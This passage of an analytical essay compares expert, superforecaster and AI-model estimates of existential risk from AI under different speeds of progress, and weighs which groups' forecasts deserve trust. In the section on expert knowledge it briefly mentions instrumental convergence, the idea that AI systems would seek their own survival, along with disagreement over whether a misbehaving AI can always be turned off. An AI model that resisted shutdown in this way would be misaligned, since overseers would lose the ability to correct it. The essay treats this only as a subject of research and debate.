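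Governments may also act before anything of that kind happens. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not meet the question's terms because Anthropic had already released both models.

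The speed of AI progress matters much less for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. Experts expected the FBI's figure for cybercrime losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. That is an increase of about half, compared with a fivefold increase in the risk of a catastrophe.

### Why the share rises

Subtracting the median for AI from the median for any cause leaves 5 points in the rapid scenario (15 minus 10) and also 5 points when no scenario is assumed (10 minus 5). In the slow scenario, an AI risk of 2% and a share of about 30% imply a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. Medians do not strictly subtract, but a simple formula fits all three cases. If *a* is the risk from AI in percentage points, AI's share is roughly

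*a* / (*a* + 5).

This gives 29% for an AI risk of 2%, 50% for 5% and 67% for 10%.

The other risks stay oddly steady. An AI that could surpass the best biologists would presumably change the danger from pandemics, either by helping attackers or by helping to develop vaccines. The experts may have expected these effects to cancel out, or counted AI-enabled disasters as AI risk. They may also have thought hard about AI in each scenario and left their other estimates unchanged. If so, the other risks in a world with very capable AI are less well understood than the shares suggest.

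In the formula, AI's share also depends heavily on how large a group thinks the other risks are. Someone who accepts the experts' 10% for AI but puts the remaining risk at 15% instead of 5% gets an AI share of 40%, even with rapid progress.

LEAP's experts were less worried than the XPT's, although they answered after four years of fast AI progress. The XPT's AI experts gave a median 12% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, while LEAP's experts gave 5%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% among all the XPT's experts and 10% among LEAP's. Dividing the AI medians by these totals makes AI's share of the risk 60% in the XPT and 50% in LEAP. The share was about 24% for the XPT's superforecasters. LEAP recruited its experts differently and includes many economists, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether individual experts became less worried.

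These figures are all about mass death. AI's share of extinction risk is probably higher, because the XPT's participants thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. The figures also leave out political disasters that kill few people. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. If AI made such a regime permanent, the result could be an existential catastrophe that these shares don't count.

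### Combining the two scenarios

Nobody knows which scenario will occur, so a reader who wants a single share has to decide how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75%, ignores everything in between, and puts the risk from other causes at 5% in both. The risk from AI is then

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%,

and the total risk is

0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 7% = 9%.

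AI's share is 4 divided by 9, or 44%.

Weighting the two shares by the probability of each world gives 0.25 × 67% + 0.75 × 29%, or 38%. This is too low because catastrophes are about twice as likely in the rapid world. That world has a 25% chance of occurring but accounts for 3.75 of the 9 percentage points of risk, so its share should get a weight of 42%.

| Chance of rapid progress | Risk from AI | Risk from any cause | AI's share |
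|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 36% |
| 25% | 4% | 9% | 44% |
| 37.5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 6% | 11% | 55% |
| 75% | 8% | 13% | 62% |

On these figures, AI accounts for more than half of the risk if the chance of rapid progress is above 37.5%. When the experts were given no scenario, their estimates for 2100 were 5% for AI and 10% in total. That makes AI's share exactly half, which matches a 37.5% chance of rapid progress. Their AI estimates for 2030 and 2050 fit a chance of only about 25%. The difference may not mean much, since people tend to give round numbers and the medians may come from different experts.

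*Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the average expert on the LEAP panel expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world best matched the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of how other people will vote, not an estimate of the chance of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be slow might still answer 20% because they expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

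In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the long, complicated question, and he recommended asking for the probability directly. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. Futures milder or more extreme than the two scenarios are also possible. One reader of the post thought that even the slow scenario assumed aggressive progress. If AI progressed more slowly than that, the risk from AI could be below 2%, and its share below 29%.

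### What the XPT found about extinction

The XPT's organisers asked a similar question about extinction in their final survey, which 78 superforecasters and up to 23 AI experts answered. In one version, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. In a second version, participants had to assume "transformative AI", meaning that world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak.

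| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, with AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, with transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, with AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, with transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 appears to more than quadruple when they assume AGI, and the experts' appears to triple. However, the questions differ. The first row is the chance that *AI* causes extinction under the tournament's definition. For the AGI rows, the organisers asked only for "the probability of human extinction", without naming a cause or a population threshold.

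Taken literally, the answers might therefore show no effect of AGI. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the experts from all fields had put it at 6%, the same as the estimates that assume AGI. Most participants probably had AI in mind, given the assumption they had just read, but nobody can tell how much of the 1% or the 6% was for other causes.

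The superforecasters' dates for AI give another reason to doubt that the whole 1% chance of extinction given AGI comes from AI. Their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, so they presumably thought AGI by 2070 had at least a 50% chance. If the whole 1% came from AI, the overall risk from AI would be at least 0.5%, but they put it at less than half that. The gap could partly come from using medians or from the difference between the two definitions of advanced AI, but it could also arise because part of the 1% came from other causes.

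If the whole 1% is AI risk, AI's share of the named risk would rise from 71% to 92%, since the superforecasters gave the other named sources about 0.09% in total. The share has less room to rise here than in LEAP, because superforecasters already thought the other sources were very unlikely to kill everyone.

The estimates for 2200 suggest that the superforecasters also considered how long AGI would have to cause harm. An arrival in 2070 leaves only 30 years before 2100, and their estimate triples when the deadline moves to 2200, while the experts' estimate rises by only a sixth. An earlier arrival would leave more time before 2100, which is one reason short timelines raise AI's share of the risk this century, even for someone who thinks AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.

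### Where progress stands in late 2026

AI has already exceeded the slow scenario in some fields. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which is more than would be expected of a capable assistant. In September it also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. Murphy and colleagues had reported a median expert estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

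Todd is a member of the LEAP panel and scored his own forecasts along with other people's. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel made. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less.

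Longer software tasks show the same pattern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts expected this figure to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

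The same experts thought AI would probably not reach eight hours until 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. Those dates now look late. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel found the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, three hours in April 2026 would become eight by early 2027 at the latest.

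The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described a stall as one plausible future for 2030, with progress hitting fundamental limits after 2025 and AI's abilities staying largely unchanged. Results since February make such a stall much less likely, although progress could still slow before 2030.

None of this yet amounts to the rapid scenario, which requires AI to match the best humans at physical as well as cognitive tasks. Tests of mathematics and programming do not measure physical work. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. The world in late 2026 is somewhere between the two scenarios, with more than three years to go.

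Many experts still expect a long wait for AI that can do nearly everything. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

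Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The rapid scenario requires more than that, because it includes physical tasks and has to arrive by 2030. On the experts' own timelines, the chance of that scenario occurring exactly as described should therefore be well below 20%, and AI's share should be nearer 36% than 50%. Panelists who expected 23% of their colleagues to choose the rapid scenario were presumably thinking of a world that resembled it more closely than the other scenarios.

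We have some reason to distrust these late dates. The median forecast in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 between a report in 2018 and a survey in 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 median was 24 years away, and so is LEAP's 2050. But experts who were wrong about mathematics tests are not necessarily wrong about every occupation, some of which depend on skills that are much harder to test.

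The recent surprises justify putting more weight on rapid progress than the panel did in 2025. Raising its probability from 25% to 50% raises AI's share of existential risk from 44% to 55%. Moving the share by those 11 points takes a large shift in beliefs about timelines, and someone who doubts the experts' estimate of a 10% risk under rapid progress could still reasonably put AI's share below half.

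AI systems now give forecasts that resemble the experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario. On 10 September 2026, the institute asked four leading models for the chance of a catastrophe without assuming a particular speed of progress. Their median forecasts for 2100 were 12.3% from AI and 19% from any cause, so AI's share was about 65%. The same calculation gives 43% for 2030. The models' estimates of AI risk by 2050 ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

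The institute also had each model assume that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had forecast. The models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July, but that supports this result less strongly than it supports ordinary forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that nobody has yet established how well AI forecasters estimate the probability of one event given another.

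## Whose estimates deserve weight?

No group has shown that it can estimate existential risk better than the others. People who give AI the highest figures tend to come from a small community that already worried about it. The superforecasters, who give lower figures, badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Business leaders, officials and academics from other fields have also rated global risks, but they were not asked how likely each risk is to end humanity.

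### Who volunteers for a tournament about extinction

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money. Some 44% of the experts said they had worked directly on causes related to existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The organisers had also advertised through blogs and Twitter, which were likely to reach people who already followed the subject.

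If a survey over-represents worried people, its median rises even when they are a minority of respondents. Suppose a tenth of the specialists in some field put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% or more, and the rest give answers spread evenly from 0% to 5%. The median for the whole field is about 2.8%. If specialists from the worried tenth make up 42% of a survey's respondents, the survey's median is about 4.3%.

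Selection raises AI's share of the risk only if the extra respondents worry more about AI relative to other dangers, and the XPT's results on this are mixed. AI made up a larger share of the stated total risk for the experts than for the superforecasters, but a smaller share of the risk from named sources. Selection may therefore have raised the experts' figures for pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

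Dropout could have made the sample even less typical, since about half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Superforecasters often spend months forecasting as a hobby, but this is unusual for working scientists. One reader of the results guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. But if mainly sceptics had left, the AI experts' median estimate should have risen during the tournament, and it fell by half.

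Not all of the superforecasters were careful either. One participant recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that one teammate believed no existential catastrophe could happen unless God decided to end the world.

### Do those who study a risk know it best?

People who work on AI risk reply that they worry because they have studied it. Virologists also chose their subject, and people don't dismiss their opinions about viruses for that reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives this reply some support, since the least concerned of the 111 AI experts it surveyed were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

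Safety researchers and other AI experts also differed widely on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap was almost as wide on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

The survey cannot show that studying the arguments makes people worried, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They were also somewhat less familiar than their colleagues with the harder concepts in machine learning. Knowing a theory's vocabulary is weak evidence that the theory is true. Researchers who study AI takeover also have no past cases to test their ideas against, whereas virologists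 can use real outbreaks.

Estimating the risk also takes knowledge that AI specialists may lack. Killing everyone would probably involve a struggle with governments and armies, and someone who builds language models has no special insight into how that would go. Superforecasters have a good record on geopolitics, but they usually start from how often similar events have happened before, and machines more capable than people have no precedent. One superforecaster in the XPT reported that many others saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that it was impossible to get them to look closely enough to see the difference.

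### What people who work on AI risk believe

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been for each of two reasons: humanity did too little technical safety research, or AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first and 30% for the second.

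These figures depend heavily on where the respondents worked. On the question about AI systems, the median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey of a similar community nine months earlier, the median chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though their definition also covered misuse and war. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but 1 of 43 in the earlier one. Bensinger also let people write any number, while the earlier survey offered a menu with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

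Social pressure can also push estimates down. One respondent to the earlier survey remembered feeling uneasy about giving a 65% probability to outcomes that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, even though the answers seemed anonymous.

Bensinger's survey cannot show how existential risk divides among its sources, because it did not ask about pandemics, nuclear war or total risk. A newer survey asked about the total without separating the causes. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. AI could account for nearly all of the 25% or much less of it.

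The attendees' comments suggest that they divided the total in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which usually refers to disempowerment by AI. Another thought full extinction fairly hard to cause, and attributed most of the probability to side effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Readers disagreed about whom the summit represents. One critic estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. They objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, given them essays by central figures to read, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that selecting guests this way was fair for an event about existential risk, that attendees' votes had decided which essays became prominent,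 and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic listed groups with different outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and thought the survey mixed a few real leaders with many people who weren't leaders.

The critics are right that the 25% figure cannot be taken to represent risk researchers in general, because people who think AI is safe, or that powerful AI is a century away, have little reason to attend. The figure is better evidence of what people with money and influence in this community believe.

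### Experts from outside the field

In August and September 2025, more than 1,300 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations rated 33 risks for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. They scored the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7 over two years and over ten. The largest group of respondents, 38%, came from business.

| Rank by severity, out of 33 | Over two years | Over ten years |
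|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| War involving states | 5 | 12 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |

For the ten-year period, this group ranked AI well above both entries that include biological risk, as most risk researchers do, but below extreme weather and two other environmental risks. AI also rose further in the ranking than any other risk from the shorter deadline to the longer one. The XPT's superforecasters also thought AI was more dangerous over longer periods.

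None of this can be converted into a share of extinction risk. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as anything that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources, and its report covers AI's effects on jobs and society as well as on security. A respondent who thinks that AI has a small chance of killing everyone, and that heatwaves are certain to kill thousands, has to rate both risks on the same seven-point scale.

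The US Congress asked for a narrower comparison, which RAND published in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concludes that the overall risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing over the next decade, while the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay constant. These conclusions describe how the threats are changing rather than how large they are.

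RAND estimated likelihoods only where it considered this feasible, and calculating AI's share of the risk would require comparable figures for every threat. The threats also overlap, since the chapter on AI discusses nuclear war and pandemics as ways AI could do harm. According to AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, the law behind the assessment defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, so these events need not be close to extinction.

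*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the June study from MIT with the low bar for catastrophe, compares AI risks only with one another. It surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming that companies and governments take no new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from the centralisation of power and 12.8% from false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

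These percentages cannot be added to give a total risk from AI. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI which helps someone make a bioweapon could count under either dangerous capabilities or weapons, and that different kinds of catastrophe probably tend to occur together. The study also had no category for pandemics or wars that don't involve AI. It shows that many AI experts expect serious harm soon, but a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction.

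The American public ranks nuclear war far above AI, and in a 2023 YouGov poll AI came seventh of nine possible causes of human extinction.

### Disagreement inside each group

The medians don't show how widely estimates varied within each group. Among the XPT's 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 15 generalists who study existential risk agreed most closely, but their estimates still varied by a factor of ten or more. Their closer agreement could come from knowledge of the subject or from having read the same books.

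Participants disagreed less about nuclear war. The superforecasters' answers clustered around one in a thousand, though one person answered one in a trillion. The nuclear experts' estimates instead varied slightly more for nuclear war than for AI, but there were only 14 of these experts.

Opinions about AI vary so much more than opinions about the other sources that they largely determine how a person divides the total risk. The superforecasters' combined median for all the other named sources is about 0.09%. Someone who accepts that figure would attribute about 1% of the risk to AI if they put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.001%, and 99% if they put it at 10%. Both AI estimates are well within the range of superforecasters' answers.

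Readers who see the margins of error can easily miss how much the forecasters disagreed. For the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval was only about twice the bottom. The interval estimates how much the median might change if the organisers repeated the exercise with similar people. It is narrow because many people gave answers near the middle, and readers can learn almost nothing from it about how far apart the other answers were.

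### What the first results can show

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers, which provide the best available test of who forecasts well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile of tournament participants.

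The experts did better on AI, though both groups underestimated it. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
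| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Someone who trusted the two groups equally before the Olympiad result should now give the experts' view of AI progress nearly four times as much weight as the superforecasters'. Multiplying all four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but that would be a mistake because the four results probably reflect a single error about how fast AI was improving. Outside AI, the experts' median forecasts on green hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air were even further from the truth than the superforecasters'.

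This is a good reason to trust the experts more about how soon capable AI will arrive, but only a weak reason to trust them more about extinction. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Experts who were worried about AI and experts who were sceptical also made very similar forecasts for the period up to 2025, so the outcomes give little help in judging which group is right about 2100.

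The results for other forecasters conflict. Members of the public who forecast more accurately gave lower estimates of existential risk. But some forecasters with outstanding records, such as the group Samotsvety, have put the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster does. There are few such forecasters, and they may share a social circle with people who worry about AI, so their estimates add only a little evidence.

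Individual participants also failed to beat the two simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions favoured these methods because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Anyone who assumed no change would also have correctly predicted human survival every year so far. Accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore come from a habit of expecting continuity, which would fail in an existential catastrophe.

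More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but that would not settle whether such AI is likely to kill everyone.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

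*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, says long-term debates are likely to stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". Reciprocal scoring, the XPT's method of rewarding people for predicting one another's answers, is one attempt at a solution. The hope is that people who understand others' reasoning well are also better judges of the question itself.

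In the XPT, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, and this was true among both experts and superforecasters.

| Median estimate | Whole group | Fifth with the best reciprocal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050, AI experts | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030, AI experts | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
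| Global catastrophe from AI by 2100, AI experts | 12% | 3% |

If reciprocal scores identify the best judges, the risk from AI is several times lower than the main medians. AI's share of the total could still be about the same, because high scorers also tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction in general.

Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds for forecasts about the end of the century. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know what the others think.

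The method can also favour popular opinions. Suppose everyone assumes that other people think roughly as they do. In a group whose median is 0.4%, someone who believes the risk is 0.5% will predict the group well, while someone who believes it is 20% will predict it badly, even if 20% is correct. Something like this may have happened in the XPT, since Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The best scorers' lower estimates are therefore a reason to doubt the highest figures for AI, but not a strong enough reason to use those estimates in place of the whole group's median.

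### The case against giving numbers

Some critics think nobody should put probabilities on existential risk. The blog AI as Normal Technology has argued that the estimates are so uncertain, and rest on so little evidence, that governments should not act on them. Answers in the XPT differed by a factor of 100 billion, which supports this view. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging tiny probabilities, either. A few dozen forecasts are enough to show whether someone's 75% predictions come true about three-quarters of the time, but testing someone's "one in a million" predictions would require millions of them.

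People also drop caveats when they repeat numbers. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the median for the AI experts alone, and the much larger group of superforecasters gave an estimate about an eighth as high. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits to how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate unprecedented events.

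However, people who decline to give a number can still imply one. LeCun has declined to give an exact probability, but he has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. On Ord's estimate for asteroids, that means less than one in a million this century. Describing a risk only in words also makes it harder for others to see what they disagree with. The AI researcher Gary Marcus has called extinction "pretty unlikely", which could mean one in ten to one reader and one in a million to another.

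When pressed, Thorstad put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%. Users of a forum where many people worry about AI thought this was not credible, but more than a tenth of the XPT's superforecasters gave an even lower figure for extinction by 2100. If people with such views stay out of surveys, the surveys' readers will think experts agree more than they do.

People who distrust the absolute figures can still compare the risks. They can judge whether a catastrophe would be more likely to come from AI than from a pandemic without deciding whether the chance of either is 1% or one in a million. This avoids the tiny probabilities that people handle worst, but the comparison is still a guess about something that has never happened.
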